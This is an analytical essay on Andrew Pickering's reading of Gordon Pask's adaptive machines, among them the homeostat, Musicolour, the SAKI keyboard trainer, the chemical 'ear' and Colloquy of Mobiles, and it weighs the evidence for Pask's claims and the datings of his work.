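# Andrew Pickering on Gordon Pask's adaptive machines and conversation theory

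## Pickering's argument about British cybernetics

Gordon Pask (1928–1996) was a British cybernetician. Cybernetics is the study of control, communication and adaptation in animals, machines and organisations, and Pask practised it largely by building machines that changed their behaviour in response to people, to one another and to their surroundings. From the 1970s he also developed conversation theory, an account of how participants reach and test a shared understanding of a topic. Those who continue to work on the theory regard it as the core of his work, but Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of science, gives more weight to the machines. His book *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), which includes a chapter on Pask, tells the history of British cybernetics through the things its practitioners made. Pickering interprets Pask's machines as demonstrations of a world that people can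 explore but never fully know.

Pask came to cybernetics through the theatre. He arrived at Cambridge around 1949 and was known there more for musical shows than for science. He and Robin McKinnon-Wood, a student of mathematics and physics he met there, set up a small company to produce musical comedy. In 1953 the two men and Pask's wife Elizabeth founded System Research Ltd, which became his base for decades. Musicolour, a light show that responded to a musician's playing, dates from the same years.

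Pickering took a doctorate in theoretical particle physics, spent a year at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, and left physics in 1975. He joined the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh, where sociologists explained scientific beliefs by the social interests of the groups that held them. His research on particle physicists did not fit this approach, because each physicist's expertise explained the field's controversies better than any outside interest did. That expertise also kept changing as the work went on, so nothing in his account stayed fixed enough to explain the rest. He describes this in an interview that accompanies his working paper *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006).

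The result was *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), which describes how researchers try something, find that the apparatus doesn't do what they wanted, change the apparatus, the plan or the theory, and try again. Pickering calls this process, in which people and things act on each other and each adjusts, a dance of agency. For some years afterwards he gave talks about three British cyberneticians without, he says, knowing why they interested him. While preparing another talk, he saw that a machine from 1948 was a small engineering model of the world as his book described it. "They were me, in a sense, and I was them," he told his interviewer. This calls for caution, because a historian who finds his own theory in his sources may have chosen the sources that contain it. Pickering (2025), in *Pickering's Cybernetics*, concedes that no cybernetician ever stated the story he tells.

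### The homeostat

Ross Ashby, who did research in mental hospitals, built the homeostat in his spare time as a machine that modeled the brain. The brain he had in mind acts rather than thinks, and keeps its owner in working order when the surroundings change.

In *Cybernetics and the Mangle*, Pickering (2002) describes how each unit of Ashby's homeostat turned an incoming electric current into an outgoing one. The current entered a coil, whose magnetic field turned a needle on top of the unit. One end of the needle dipped into a trough of water with a constant voltage across it, and the needle's position determined how much current flowed out. A single unit did nothing, but Ashby connected four, each feeding its output to the other three, so that a disturbance in one travelled through the others and back.

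Then the currents either died away, with the needles settling near the middle of their range, or grew and drove the needles towards the ends. When a needle passed a set limit, a relay tripped and a stepping switch moved to its next position, changing the unit's internal resistance or reversing its polarity. The switch had 25 settings, and Ashby took the resistance values from a table of random numbers, so each new circuit was a random guess. If it failed, the needle strayed again and the switch moved on. The search stopped only when the units' combined settings kept every needle within its limits. Ashby called such a machine ultrastable because it returned to balance from any starting point. His colleague Grey Walter, who built small robots, was less impressed and named it *Machina sopora*, roughly "the sleeping machine".

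Ashby could also lock a unit's circuit, so that the unit held firm and the others had to adapt to it. This set-up was asymmetric. In the symmetric kind, every unit was free to change and each adapted to the others. Pickering (2010), in the talk *Sketches of Another Future*, takes the two as models of how people treat one another. Ashby thought of psychiatry asymmetrically, with the doctor staying fixed while the patient kept reconfiguring until something like normality appeared. In a private note of 1958 he imagined a "Blitz therapy" of LSD, then hypnosis under the drug, then electric shock under the hypnosis. He thought of social planning symmetrically, with planners and the people they planned for adjusting to each other.

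According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer, who founded management cybernetics, "took the symmetric fork in the road". Beer called this kind of symmetric interaction reciprocal vetoing, and two homeostats can illustrate it. When the first goes out of range, its switch moves, and the second unit's wiring has ruled out the first one's old setting. Later the second goes out of range, and the first rules out one of its settings in the same way. The vetoes end when both units are within limits at once, without either having imposed a state on the other or holding any record of how the other works.

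Cyberneticians use the word variety for the number of states a system can be in. Four units with 25 settings each have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and a fifth unit multiplies that by 25. Ashby showed in the 1950s that the time to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with variety and soon exceeds the age of the universe. Pickering reports this in his essay for Yuk Hui's *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024) and uses it to explain why meetings in which everyone argues with everyone end in exhaustion. Beer's later remedy was a fixed pattern that limited who talked with whom at each stage. So free mutual adjustment works in small groups, or in large ones that somebody has first given a structure. Pickering acknowledges this limit on the homeostat as a model for living together.

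### A science of the unknowable

Beer also named the kind of system that calls for adaptation: the "exceedingly complex" system. In 1959 he sorted systems into simple, complex and exceedingly complex, and insisted that the classes shaded into one another. A window catch and billiards are simple. Digital computers and planetary systems are complex, but science can in principle know and predict them. Nobody can ever fully describe or predict an exceedingly complex system, and Beer gave just three examples: the brain, the company and the economy. As Pickering reads him, a system can be exceedingly complex either because it is too intricate for anyone to understand fully or because it keeps changing, so that today's knowledge goes out of date.

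Pickering's main contrast is between physicists, who assume that the world has a definite structure and try to describe it, and British cyberneticians, who began with systems that could not be described and asked how to get along with them anyway. He sees this as a difference in ontology, that is, in their accounts of what the world is made of and how it behaves, rather than in how we come to know it.

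Beer's work at a steel-rolling mill in Templeborough, which *The Cybernetic Brain* describes in detail, best shows how there can be a science of what one cannot know. His team took nineteen kinds of figure from the mill and its market and reduced them to twelve daily indices, each of which depended on ratios of expected to actual performance. Beer assumed that no model of such a business could be adequate, so he weighted the model's raw predictions by a running measure of how accurate they had been. This one correcting factor combined the effects of everything the analysts had overlooked, including their arithmetic errors, and nobody needed to separate them. Beer said he had worked this way successfully for ten years.

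Beer still used many models and measurements, but he gave up hope that they would ever be complete. Similarly, Pickering told his interviewer that he never argued for doing away with representation, only for seeing it as something that happens in the course of acting. In The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, an interview with the writer Evgeny Morozov, he says that we may never learn what is inside a black box, but we are always doing things to it and getting things back, and the question is how to get along.

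Pickering uses the term "ontological theatre" for a device or project that acts out a picture of how the world is. An orrery, the clockwork model of the solar system, acts out a world of regular and predictable motion. A group of homeostats acts out a world in which each part adapts by trial and error to others whose workings are hidden from it. Pask's machines act out the same picture as the homeostats, with a human being as one of the units.

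Pickering's argument is also political. Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, called it a science of control, and critics have criticized it for that ever since. Pickering answers that nobody can control an exceedingly complex system the way a thermostat controls a temperature. One can at most draw the system into one's activities through give and take, which Pickering calls "conversation", a term he borrows from Pask.

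This argument is persuasive about brains and economies, but Pickering extends it to the whole world. In his 2010 talk he says the world "just is made up of" exceedingly complex systems, whereas Beer had classed billiards and the planets as knowable. No machine can settle that difference. Machines used as theatre can make a picture of the world vivid and show that it is coherent enough to build from, but a row of homeostats is not evidence that everything else resembles them.

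Pickering can show that the picture changes what people attempt, and his favourite example is Beer and Pask's idea of using a pond as a brain. Around 1960 Beer wanted an artificial brain for an automatic factory, something like a large homeostat that would keep the firm and its market in balance. He and Pask reasoned that any living system that adapts is already a brain in Ashby's sense, so perhaps nobody had to build one. Beer thought a pond was better than a manager at surviving what it could not foresee, though not at reasoning. He compared this ability to the way a human body keeps its temperature steady without conscious thought. Pickering remarks that we would quickly die if we had to run all such bodily processes consciously.

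Beer tried this first with *Daphnia*, a small freshwater crustacean. He fed them iron filings so that electromagnets could carry signals to the colony, but the water filled with tiny magnets and whatever order had begun to form collapsed. He also tried *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that respond to light, but they tended to lie still. By 1962 he had moved on to a tank of mixed pond life, which he tinkered with in the middle of the night, and the work stopped there. Pickering attributes the failure to practical difficulties and sees no fault in the principle. This seems too generous, because a pond adapts to maintain itself, and the whole proposal depended on getting it to respond to a factory's orders. The weaker claim still holds, though. It is hard to imagine that anyone who thought of matter as inert material to be shaped to a design would have tried this.

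### Enframing and revealing

Pickering describes what such projects have in common by borrowing a contrast between enframing and revealing from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Enframing is the habit of imposing a plan on the world and treating whatever does not fit as waste. Pickering's example is the computer chip, which is junk unless it handles its ones and zeros as the designers intended. Revealing, which the pond exemplifies, is staying open to what the world offers, for better or worse.

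Pickering raises the objection that Beer also had a plan, since he wanted a replacement for the factory's managers. He answers that nobody expected the pond to manage as a person would. Pask, who developed the idea further in print than Beer did, held that a biological computer would have its own style of management, and that people would have to find out what it was and whether they could live with it. Beer therefore fixed the goal but left open how the pond would reach it. This makes revealing a matter of degree, which is probably the most useful way to understand it.

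Pickering thinks enframing does harm when it is the only stance available. In the 2010 talk he blames it for the flooding of New Orleans, the War on Terror and the banking collapse, but these are large events to attribute to one attitude, and he does not argue the cases. He wants a visible alternative to enframing without asking anyone to give it up, which is why he calls the cybernetic projects "sketches of another future". They are models for doing architecture, management or art differently, and the more such models people have, the better they will cope with a future they cannot foresee.

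Pickering's 2024 essay ends with a more recent and less eccentric sketch, the management of the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River. The dam, finished in 1963, deprived the river below it of sandbanks. In 1983 engineers had to release a lot of water to stop the lake behind the dam from overflowing, and the flood unexpectedly rebuilt the banks. The dam's managers have since staged floods on purpose, watched what the river does, and adjusted the next one. The banks still erode between floods, but the programme more or less maintains them when it times its floods to coincide with natural ones on two tributaries, which bring the sediment down. This makes a better case for Pickering's approach than the pond does, because it works and uses the same dam that caused the problem.

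At the 2003 interview, an audience member objected that an army could use the cybernetic picture of the world to dominate others, and Pickering conceded the point: "There's nothing magically good about this ontology and its project." He had just come across the US Defense Department's plans for "netcentric" warfare. Ashby's Blitz therapy is an example from within cybernetics, since it rests on the same machine as Beer's reciprocal vetoing, but with one unit locked. The world's unknowability alone gives nobody a reason to share control. The politics Pickering likes comes from symmetric adaptation, in which both sides adjust to each other. Adopting it is a separate choice, which Pask and Beer made and Ashby often did not.

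### Who paid for it

Pickering returns to what he calls the social basis of cybernetics, meaning jobs, money and successors, throughout the book, including twice in the chapter on Pask. Ashby built the homeostat as a hobby, Walter made his robots at home, and Beer's daughter remembers weekend walks to collect pond water. Pickering calls these people amateurs, and he told Amelia Davenport in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain* (2021) that this helped them, because no institution held them to account and they could go in any direction, which sometimes worked. But the second generation, Pask's, found no jobs and no obvious source of funds.

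Ashby and Walter had salaries in brain research, but Pask made his living from cybernetics. Scott (2019), in *On Becoming a Cybernetician*, recalls a six-month placement as a research assistant at System Research, an independent, non-profit organisation in Richmond, Surrey, where Pask was research director. The company, a non-profit since 1961, got much of its money from the United States Army and Air Force, and also worked for government bodies and research councils in Britain and America. "Amateur" is therefore an odd word for Pask, who was free of academic departments but depended on clients, several of them military. This military funding also fits poorly with the idea of cybernetics as an escape from domination. Pickering admits to Davenport that the military connection is "a sort of original sin for many people", and that apart from Wiener he can hardly think of a cybernetician who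 refused such work.

Pask nearly gained a secure academic position. In the later 1960s Beer, then development director of the International Publishing Corporation, conceived a National Institute of Cybernetics at the new Brunel University, west of London, with posts for Pask and another cybernetician, Frank George. The corporation's chairman, Cecil King, promised part of the endowment. The rest was to come from a dinner for the British establishment, with Lord Mountbatten on the guest list. Before the dinner, King was removed in a boardroom coup that Beer had a hand in. Beer had never managed to explain even the basics of cybernetics to the new chairman, Hugh Cudlipp, and the dinner raised no money. Brunel went ahead with King's money alone, and the institute soon shrank to an ordinary department. *The Cybernetic Brain* quotes Beer's recollection that Pask was "greatly disappointed". Pask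 had meant to bring System Research into the institute. Instead, he kept the company going and took a part-time chair.

Pickering counts the cybernetics department at Brunel as the high point of cybernetics as an institution in Britain. He argues that the lack of such places explains the fate of projects like biological computing as much as their technical failures do, since the electronic computer would not have got far in the hands of a few hobbyists either. The comparison is partly fair, but early computers, unlike the pond experiments in biological computing, gave their backers usable answers. At Brunel, Pask supervised doctoral students on subjects including teaching machines and architecture. The department closed in the early 1980s, and his students had to improvise their careers much as he had.

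## Musicolour, teaching machines and chemical threads

Long before the plans for Brunel, Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood were trying to make a living from machines they had begun building as students. They took the Musicolour light show around theatres and dance halls, and later sold a machine that trained keyboard operators. Pask also spent nights growing iron threads in dishes of chemicals, though this work had no obvious commercial use. Pickering's interpretation depends on how much of a machine's behaviour its builders left undetermined, which varied widely among these machines.

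### Musicolour

Pask built the first version of Musicolour in 1953. He was interested in synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers another, so that a person may see colours when they hear music. He wondered whether a machine could learn links between sounds and patterns of light. Bird and Di Paolo describe the result in detail in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, relying mainly on an essay Pask published in 1971.

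A microphone and an amplifier passed the music to a bank of up to eight filters. The early filters each picked out a band of pitches, and later versions also had filters for rhythm and for attack, which is how sharply a note begins. Each filter had eight settings, which changed the band of pitches or the length of a delay. The machine averaged each filter's output over a short period. An average above a threshold counted as 1 and anything else as 0, and these values controlled the dimmers on the lights. The filter's setting also turned a motor-driven wheel of patterns or colours, which determined what the audience saw.

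Each threshold followed the average level of its input, so a sound that went on unchanged soon stopped triggering the lights. This fading response to a repeated input is usually called habituation, and Pask described it as the machine getting bored. In the invented figures below, the threshold is the running average plus 1, and after each input the average moves halfway towards that input.

| Input | Average beforehand | Threshold | Output |
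|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 7.75 | 8.75 | 1 |

The steady 8 triggers the lights twice before the average catches up with it. A jump to 12 brings the lights back. Three steps of silence after that would lower the threshold to about 2.2, so even a faint sound would trigger them. The real machine also became more sensitive the longer a silence lasted, and Pask added a control to limit disruption from stray noises.

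Musicolour also changed its filter settings, based on how much a filter's output differed from the others' and how long ago each setting was last used. Pask wanted varied outputs and wanted the machine to try every setting, so the rule favoured settings it had not used recently. A player who kept repeating a phrase would therefore lose the lights, and might then find that the same phrase produced different patterns. Haque (2007), in *Gordon Pask's MusiColour Machine*, warns against confusing this with disco lights, which follow volume and pitch according to preset rules.

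Pask found the machine "eminently trainable". A performer who liked seeing a certain pattern with high notes could strengthen the link by accentuating that feature of the music. Players used to how the machine chose its settings went further and linked whole groups of musical features to patterns that developed over time. Nobody had wired these links in. Once a player and the machine had settled into a routine, the routine survived some outside disturbance, and Pask wrote that by then "the performer conceives the machine as an extension of himself". He also made "rough and ready" studies in which short sequences of lights set off particular responses in the performers, much as a crude model with a red belly makes a stickleback attack. All of these observations come from Pask, who invented the machine.

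The prototype was small enough for parties, but the version that toured the north of England filled two vans and took five people to set up. It then accompanied a marionette show, *Moon Music*, at the Boltons Theatre in South Kensington. Pask thought lights and puppets "unhappy bedfellows", and after a week of technical trouble the stage manager left and the show closed. The rent was paid for the month, so Pask, McKinnon-Wood and their music director, Jone Parry, used the remaining weeks to turn it into a concert.

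Bird and Di Paolo date the theatre show to 1955, but History of Information's *Gordon Pask Creates a Sound-Actuated Interactive Light Show* reproduces a flyer for Musicolour at the Boltons Theatre Club and dates it to January 1954. A flyer from the time is better evidence than a later account, so 1954 seems more likely, although that date leaves barely a year for the prototype, the parties and the tour.

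Pask next tried working with dancers, in a piece called *Nocturne*, and thought it showed some promise, but the project was running into debt. He looked into adapting the machine for jukeboxes. A new partner, Cecil Landau, and a regular engagement at Churchill's Club in London saved the project from bankruptcy. The club was intimate, and people danced in response to the lights as well as the music. After a year Musicolour moved to the Locarno in Streatham, a ballroom for several thousand people with a 120-kilowatt lighting rig. Exit signs and other things distracted the dancers from the display, and Musicolour became, in Pask's words, "another fancy lighting effect". He and McKinnon-Wood shelved it in 1957 after a last ball.

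The machine could adapt to the music in Streatham as well as it had at Churchill's, but hardly anyone there adapted to it. For the adaptation to be symmetric, people had to be able to see what the lights were doing and have a reason to care.

With an attentive musician, Musicolour closely fits Pickering's idea of a dance of agency, and the player doesn't need to know anything about the circuits. But the machine itself was knowable. Eight filters with eight settings each have 8⁸, or 16,777,216, combinations, far more than Ashby's four-unit homeostat had. Still, Pask had chosen every setting, drawn every pattern wheel into the design and written down the rule for moving between them. In Stafford Beer's classification, Musicolour was complex, and only the musician was exceedingly complex. Pask could not, however, have described beforehand how a particular evening with a particular player would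 go.

### SAKI, the keyboard trainer

After Musicolour the two men concentrated on teaching machines, for which there was a market. In 1956 they and Elizabeth Pask had applied for a patent on a range of devices for helping an operator perform a skill. One was SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor. It trained people to use a Hollerith key punch, which made holes in cards so that a machine could read the data on them. The operator worked the punch's twelve keys with one hand, pressing one key for a digit and two for a letter.

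The patent compares good teaching to a game in which a private tutor keeps the task hard enough to be interesting but never so hard that the pupil is lost. This is difficult to automate because the pupil keeps changing. Statisticians call a system stationary if its statistics stay the same over time, for example if state A continues to lead to B in 80 per cent of cases and to C in 20 per cent. Somebody learning to type is nonstationary, so a fixed description of their skill soon goes out of date. Pask's solution was a machine that updated its record of the pupil as the pupil changed.

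SAKI displayed four lines of 24 characters for the operator to punch, and a panel of lights, laid out like the keyboard, showed which key to press. At first the characters came slowly and the lights were bright. Each item had its own capacitor, which stored electric charge. The capacitor charged from when the operator pressed the right key until the next item appeared, so a quicker answer left more charge. If items came every four seconds and the operator took one second to answer, the capacitor would charge for three. By the end of the four lines, the machine had a rough record of the operator's skill at every item.

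The machine then repeated the line on which the operator had been slowest on average. This time the charge on each capacitor determined how long the operator had for that item, and how brightly and how long its light shone. As an item became easy, its light faded until only the character was left. Losing the light made mistakes more likely at first, and when the operator made one, the machine restored both the light and the extra time. Operators hit plateaus, but could finish with no lights and with equal proficiency on every key.

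A prototype had varied the difficulty of a whole line at once, according to the operator's average, and performance swung back and forth. The average didn't show which keys the operator knew, so when it was good, the prototype made every item harder, including those still unlearned, and the operator began to fail. The average then dropped and the prototype made every item easier, including those already mastered, so the average recovered and the cycle repeated. Pask therefore had the machine set the difficulty of each item separately.

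Beer tried a version of SAKI as a complete novice and was punching eight keys a second within 45 minutes. That is hard to believe as a measure of skill, since it equals 28,800 keys an hour and an expert managed between 7,000 and 10,000. Bird and Di Paolo also find the rate surprising and think he was probably doing exercises with single keys. Pask later reported that novices reached expert level in four to six weeks with two 35-minute sessions each working day, or roughly 23 to 35 hours in total. He estimated that this cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent compared with other methods. Cybernetic Developments bought the rights in 1961 and sold or leased fifty machines. It was unexpectedly difficult to persuade the buyers to train people on them, because some preferred to own one as a status symbol.

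SAKI also fits part of Pickering's account. It contained no theory of how people learn, and its operator could use it without a theory of capacitors. Pask described his method as joining two systems that nobody could measure separately, so that together they settled into a stable, measurable state. Two homeostats reach a balance in much the same way.

But the operator's target speed and accuracy were fixed in advance, and no response could change them. In terms of the homeostat, this part was locked. Beer, who admired the machine, summed up the experience of using it with the words "In short, you are being conditioned." He later complained that the engineers had taken the cybernetic invention away because they saw it as a device for teaching people to type, while Pask had wanted a person and a machine to form one self-balancing whole. Pask believed from watching people that they cared more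 about reaching a stable relationship with the machine than about any score. He may have been right about the operators, but the firms that leased SAKI did so to improve their operators' scores.

### Growing an ear

Musicolour and SAKI could adapt only through channels their builders had provided. Musicolour had a microphone and filters for pitch, attack and rhythm, so practice could never have made it respond to the heat of the room. Pask wanted a machine that could select for itself which features of its surroundings to respond to. Beer wanted the same thing, and thought fixed circuits were a liability in a machine meant to develop beyond its design. In 1956 Beer had devised games in which coloured lights guided children's moves until they had solved simultaneous equations without knowing it. He then tried mice, with cheese as the reward, and later pond life, while Pask tried metal.

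Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a supply that limited the total current. Iron came out of the solution and formed threads between the electrodes, mostly where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it drew more of the current. This changed the voltages at the electrodes and therefore where the next threads grew. A thread that carried no current tended to dissolve in the acid. Growing threads put out fine branches in many directions, and most of these dissolved, leaving the one along the path of greatest current. Because the total current was limited, a thread that took more left less for its neighbours, although unstable threads close together sometimes merged.

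The dish had a simple kind of memory. If Pask grew a stable network and then redistributed the current, a different network slowly formed. When he restored the original distribution, the old network tended to grow back. The longer a network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it returned.

Beer regularly came down from Sheffield to work through the night with Pask. On one of those nights, in 1956 or 1957, they tested how much disruption the threads could survive. Pask had already found that threads would grow over barriers placed in their way. This time they cut pieces out of the threads and watched each gap travel from one electrode to the other until it closed. They still thought this was a trivial test of what Ashby called ultrastability, so Pask suggested trying sound, which the dish had not been built to detect.

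Pask and Beer measured the electrical response at one or more electrodes and rewarded a response to sound with more current. More current produced more growth, but they did not specify what form it should take. Towards dawn they hung a microphone out of the window over Baker Street to pick up the traffic. Beer leaned out while Pask watched the dish and announced, "It's growing an ear."

Pask also reported more orderly experiments, which Bird and Di Paolo summarise. He trained a network to respond to a 50 Hz tone and, with further training, to tell 50 Hz from 100 Hz. Other networks responded to magnetism or to differences in acidity. Bird and Di Paolo give no training time for any of these. The only indication of how long an ear took to grow is Beer's memory of a single night, published in 2001. By then he could not remember exactly how they had delivered the reward.

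This is thin documentation for such a remarkable claim. It is unclear from the published account whether the microphone's electrical signal went into the dish as a current or drove a loudspeaker that shook the liquid. If it went in as a current, the microphone detected the sound and the threads had only learned to respond to a changing voltage, which is a much weaker claim. The two tones could also be confused with electrical interference, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and equipment that converts it to direct current commonly leaves a ripple at 100 Hz. One way to check would be to switch off the sound, leave the wiring in place and see whether the dish still responded. Bird and Di Paolo mention no such control and acknowledge that clear experimental details are lacking, even though Pask continued the work in Heinz von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois.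 They also cite page 262 of Pask's 1959 conference paper, but according to Pangaro (2021), in *Pask Collection*, that paper runs from page 877 to page 922.

### Later threads and evolved circuits

Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication of the ear. Since Pask's experiments, artists and engineers have grown metal threads, sometimes without having heard of him. In 1997 the artist Richard Brown sealed copper, aluminium and iron between sheets of glass with a conducting solution, and eight years later iron tendrils began to spread through it. *Pask Present* (Glanville and Müller, 2008), the catalogue of a Vienna exhibition, describes this piece and a later one that Brown based on Pask's experiments, in which copper threads in several glasses share a limited supply. It also describes a memory device from Axon Technologies in which a metal thread grows to make a connection and recedes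 to break it, in nanoseconds when fully miniaturised. STEMarts' *Gordon Pask* lists *Biopoiesis*, a 2012 art project also inspired by Pask's experiments.

These works make it entirely believable that the threads grew, dissolved and competed, and Axon's device shows that a thread can store a state. But none of them has grown a sensor, which is the part of Pask's work that most needs repeating.

The closest parallels come from electronics. In 1997 Adrian Thompson set out to make a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. Rather than design it, he used a program that varied the connections on a reconfigurable chip, kept the best versions and varied them again. The resulting circuit worked without the timing components any engineer would have used. Thompson still supplied its input as an electrical signal, so it resembles Pask's tone experiments but not his claim about a new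 sense. Bird and a colleague, Layzell, later came closer with their "evolved radio". Bird and Di Paolo call it probably the first device since Pask's ear to have configured a novel sensor. Bird is judging his own work, but the example makes Pask's idea more credible because it suggests that selection by results can produce a sensor nobody specified, although it cannot show that iron threads did so in the 1950s.

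### Beyond design

The threads matter more to Pickering's argument than the light show or the keyboard trainer. *Beyond design* (Pickering, 2009) uses a contrast from Heidegger to distinguish two paradigms in the history of science and technology, the Modern and the cybernetic. Beer and Pask's biological computing represents the second, which "does not seek to dominate nature through knowledge", and Pask's dish is a good example. Pask supplied the electrodes, the solution and the reward, and the iron threads grew into a working structure that he did not have to design or even understand. As Pask put it, "the designer need not specify the set of possible entities."

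In *H-*, an essay published by Metanexus, Pickering describes how such a system was supposed to end up running a factory. A human manager would watch it perform and reinforce the moves he or she approved of. Once the results were tolerable, the manager could leave and the factory would be run by "a pond or some electrochemical threads or whatever". Pickering suggests that the trained system would have acquired the manager's competence without any of the manager's thoughts. He offers this, half seriously, as a cybernetic alternative to the hope of uploading one's mind to a computer.

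A dish that can tell two tones apart is a long way from that. The trainer also still decides a great deal. Pask claimed that his electrochemical systems could change their own criteria of relevance, and if the ear was real, they did grow a new way of detecting sound. But sound was relevant only because Pask raised the current when the dish responded to it. In another experiment, a different reward produced a magnetic sensor. As with Beer's pond, the trainer set the goal and left only the means open, though the threads left far more of the means open than Musicolour did.

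A more general objection to building things in order to learn from them is that builders only get back what they put in. Bird and Di Paolo accept this for a fully specified machine, which can confirm that a design works but not much else. They argue that a builder who sets only broad constraints can be surprised by the result and may have to revise a theory because of it. But something that nobody designed in detail may be as hard to understand as anything in nature. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg observed that it is much easier to build something that behaves in complicated ways than to work out why it does so.

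One response is to make each new system only slightly less specified than the last, so that the old analysis mostly still applies. Pask preferred to give up on taking the system apart. Pask (1960), in *The Natural History of Networks*, contends that anyone who wants to use a network's ability to organise itself has to look at it as a natural historian would. His examples of such networks include a marsh and a colony of microorganisms. On this view, one gets to know a dish of threads by interacting with it over time and noting what regularly happens. This is very close to what Pickering admires in cybernetics. The approach is reasonable for a marsh but less satisfactory for the ear, because the same regularities would also have to appear in someone else's dish.

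## Colloquy of Mobiles, theatre and adaptive buildings

In the 1960s Pask went from single machines to environments where several machines or a crowd of people could respond to one another at once. He finished only one of three such projects, *Colloquy of Mobiles*. He made it for Cybernetic Serendipity, an exhibition on technology and the arts that Jasia Reichardt curated at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London from 2 August to 20 October 1968. Before that he had worked on the other two, which never opened: a theatre whose audience would steer the plot, and the Fun Palace, a building that would rearrange itself around its users.

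The Colloquy consisted of five large figures hanging from a metal frame, and took up about five metres by four. Two were rectangular aluminium "males", and three were rounded, translucent fibreglass "females" by the theatre designer Yolanda Sonnabend. Pask and his colleagues Tony Watts and Mark Dowson used relays and simple electronics to build the special-purpose computer that ran the figures (Rosen, 2008, *The control of control*). Pask called the sexes a "whimsy" in his catalogue text (reproduced in Rekveld, *colloquy of mobiles*), and was equally happy for people to see the figures as guests chatting at a cocktail party.

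### One encounter

Each figure had two built-in drives, O for orange and P for puce, and tried to reduce whichever it was currently pursuing. A male could reduce its O drive only by getting orange light to fall on a particular part of its own body. It had a strong lamp but could not light itself. A female had no such lamp, but it had a mirror that tilted up and down. Fernández (2005), in *Gordon Pask: Cybernetic Polymath*, quotes Pask's description of what happened when the two met:

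1. The male sends out a flashing beam as it turns. The flashes identify which male it is and which drive it wants to reduce.
2. If the beam falls on the receptor of a female that is trying to cooperate, the female makes a sound in time with the flashes.
3. The male detects the match between sound and flashes and stops turning, unless the other male prevents it. It then shines an intense orange light at the female for a minimum period, which at first makes its O drive rise.
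4. The female moves its mirror until the light bounces back onto the right receptor. The male makes a sound in reply and keeps the light on, and its O drive falls.
5. If the light keeps missing, or something interrupts it, the encounter soon ends. Otherwise it goes on until the male's drives have changed enough to give it a different goal.

The males' mountings linked their movements, so they competed for these opportunities. One male needed the light on its upper sensors and the other on its lower ones, and Pask imagined males that needed orange light in one place and puce in another. A female therefore had to learn a mirror position for each case, and Pask wrote that she "can learn that trick also."

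Fernández could not establish from the surviving documents how much of this the figures actually learned or what circuits produced the learning. She mentions that Pask had trouble getting the figures to tell the colours apart. Rosen adds that Pask's published flowcharts do not fully match the simpler machine he built.

Pickering's description of the Colloquy as robots that adapted to one another reciprocally is only partly right. Pask wrote that every figure learned how to use its programmes, and a male did stop turning when a female answered. But the place where a male needed the light was fixed, or "locked" in the homeostat's terms, so the female had to do the adjusting. Fernández makes a related criticism, objecting to the "strongly gendered explanations" of the figures' behaviour.

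### Joining in

Visitors could intervene with torches and mirrors. Pask expected that their goals might be alien to the figures' goals, since a visitor might just want to arrange the mobiles in a pleasing pattern. Rosen points out that visitors' torches also repeatedly undid what the male and female figures had learned about each other.

Pask intended the Colloquy as an example of an "aesthetically potent environment". He meant surroundings that people are likely to enjoy and that shape how they enjoy them. Such an environment encourages people to explore it, learn about it and form concepts at several levels, and it guides them as they do so. The idea is based on the psychological claim that people seek novelty and enjoy learning to control it. The environment must offer enough novelty to hold their attention, but not so much that they can't make sense of it.

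A painting can meet this definition. Pask thought that people looking at one hold a kind of internal conversation between their representation of the picture and their immediate awareness. A machine that responds lets a scientist observe part of this conversation. It also lets the visitor switch between the roles of viewer and artist. "Whether there is virtue in this, I do not know," Pask commented. Rosen draws the less comfortable conclusion that visitors to Pask's installations were always experimental subjects as well.

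Accounts differ on what those subjects did. Pask recalled in 1982 that visitors stayed for hours, danced with the mobiles and formed coalitions with them. Dowson doubted that anyone could have interacted with the mobiles effectively or worked out their behaviour just by watching. Dowson's account is more convincing, because he had no theory of enjoyment to defend and because the five-step exchange above is hard to follow even on paper. Visitors may well have enjoyed the Colloquy for hours, but that would not mean they had learned how the mobiles communicated. Another exhibit, Edward Ihnatowicz's *SAM*, was one of the most popular works in the show. It was a flower-like head that turned towards sounds by comparing the signals from two microphones.

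### Rebuilding the Colloquy

In late 2017 Paul Pangaro, who taught interaction design in Detroit, and the fabricator TJ McLeish began work on a full-size replica. Pangaro and McLeish (2018), in *Colloquy of Mobiles 2018 Project*, explain that Pask wrote his detailed description before anyone had built the installation. They found "yes" and "no" reversed in one flowchart and figures in the wrong positions in the drawings. Pask had also given the wrong location for the males' sensors. They corrected these errors with the help of photographs and low-resolution copies of films from 1968, and derived the females' shape from photographs taken from several angles.

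Pangaro's students wrote out an encounter in twelve steps. In their version, the female identifies the male's drive from the speed of the flashes. If her own drive matches, she answers and searches with the mirror. After a success, her drive falls by one point, and then she stores the mirror's angle in a short-term memory.

The replica runs on modern digital electronics. Watts had died, and Pangaro and McLeish could not find Dowson, although Rosen had cited his recollections ten years earlier. Pangaro and McLeish were confident that they could reproduce the original's movements and timing from the films and descriptions. This is reasonable for what an audience could see, but even if the replica's memory works, we cannot infer from it how well the original's memory worked.

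Living Architecture Systems' *The Colloquy of Mobiles* dates the replica's first showing, in Detroit, to 1 May 2018. The replica then went to the Centre Pompidou in Paris, in September 2020 according to Living Architecture Systems. Pangaro (2021), in *Colloquy of Mobiles at ZKM*, dates its unveiling there to 26 February 2020, and he is more likely to be right because he helped build it. The replica now belongs to ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe, which calls the Colloquy the first example of machines conversing with machines. Ashby's homeostats had adjusted to one another twenty years earlier, so this claim is true only if conversing means exchanging signals that identify the sender and its request.

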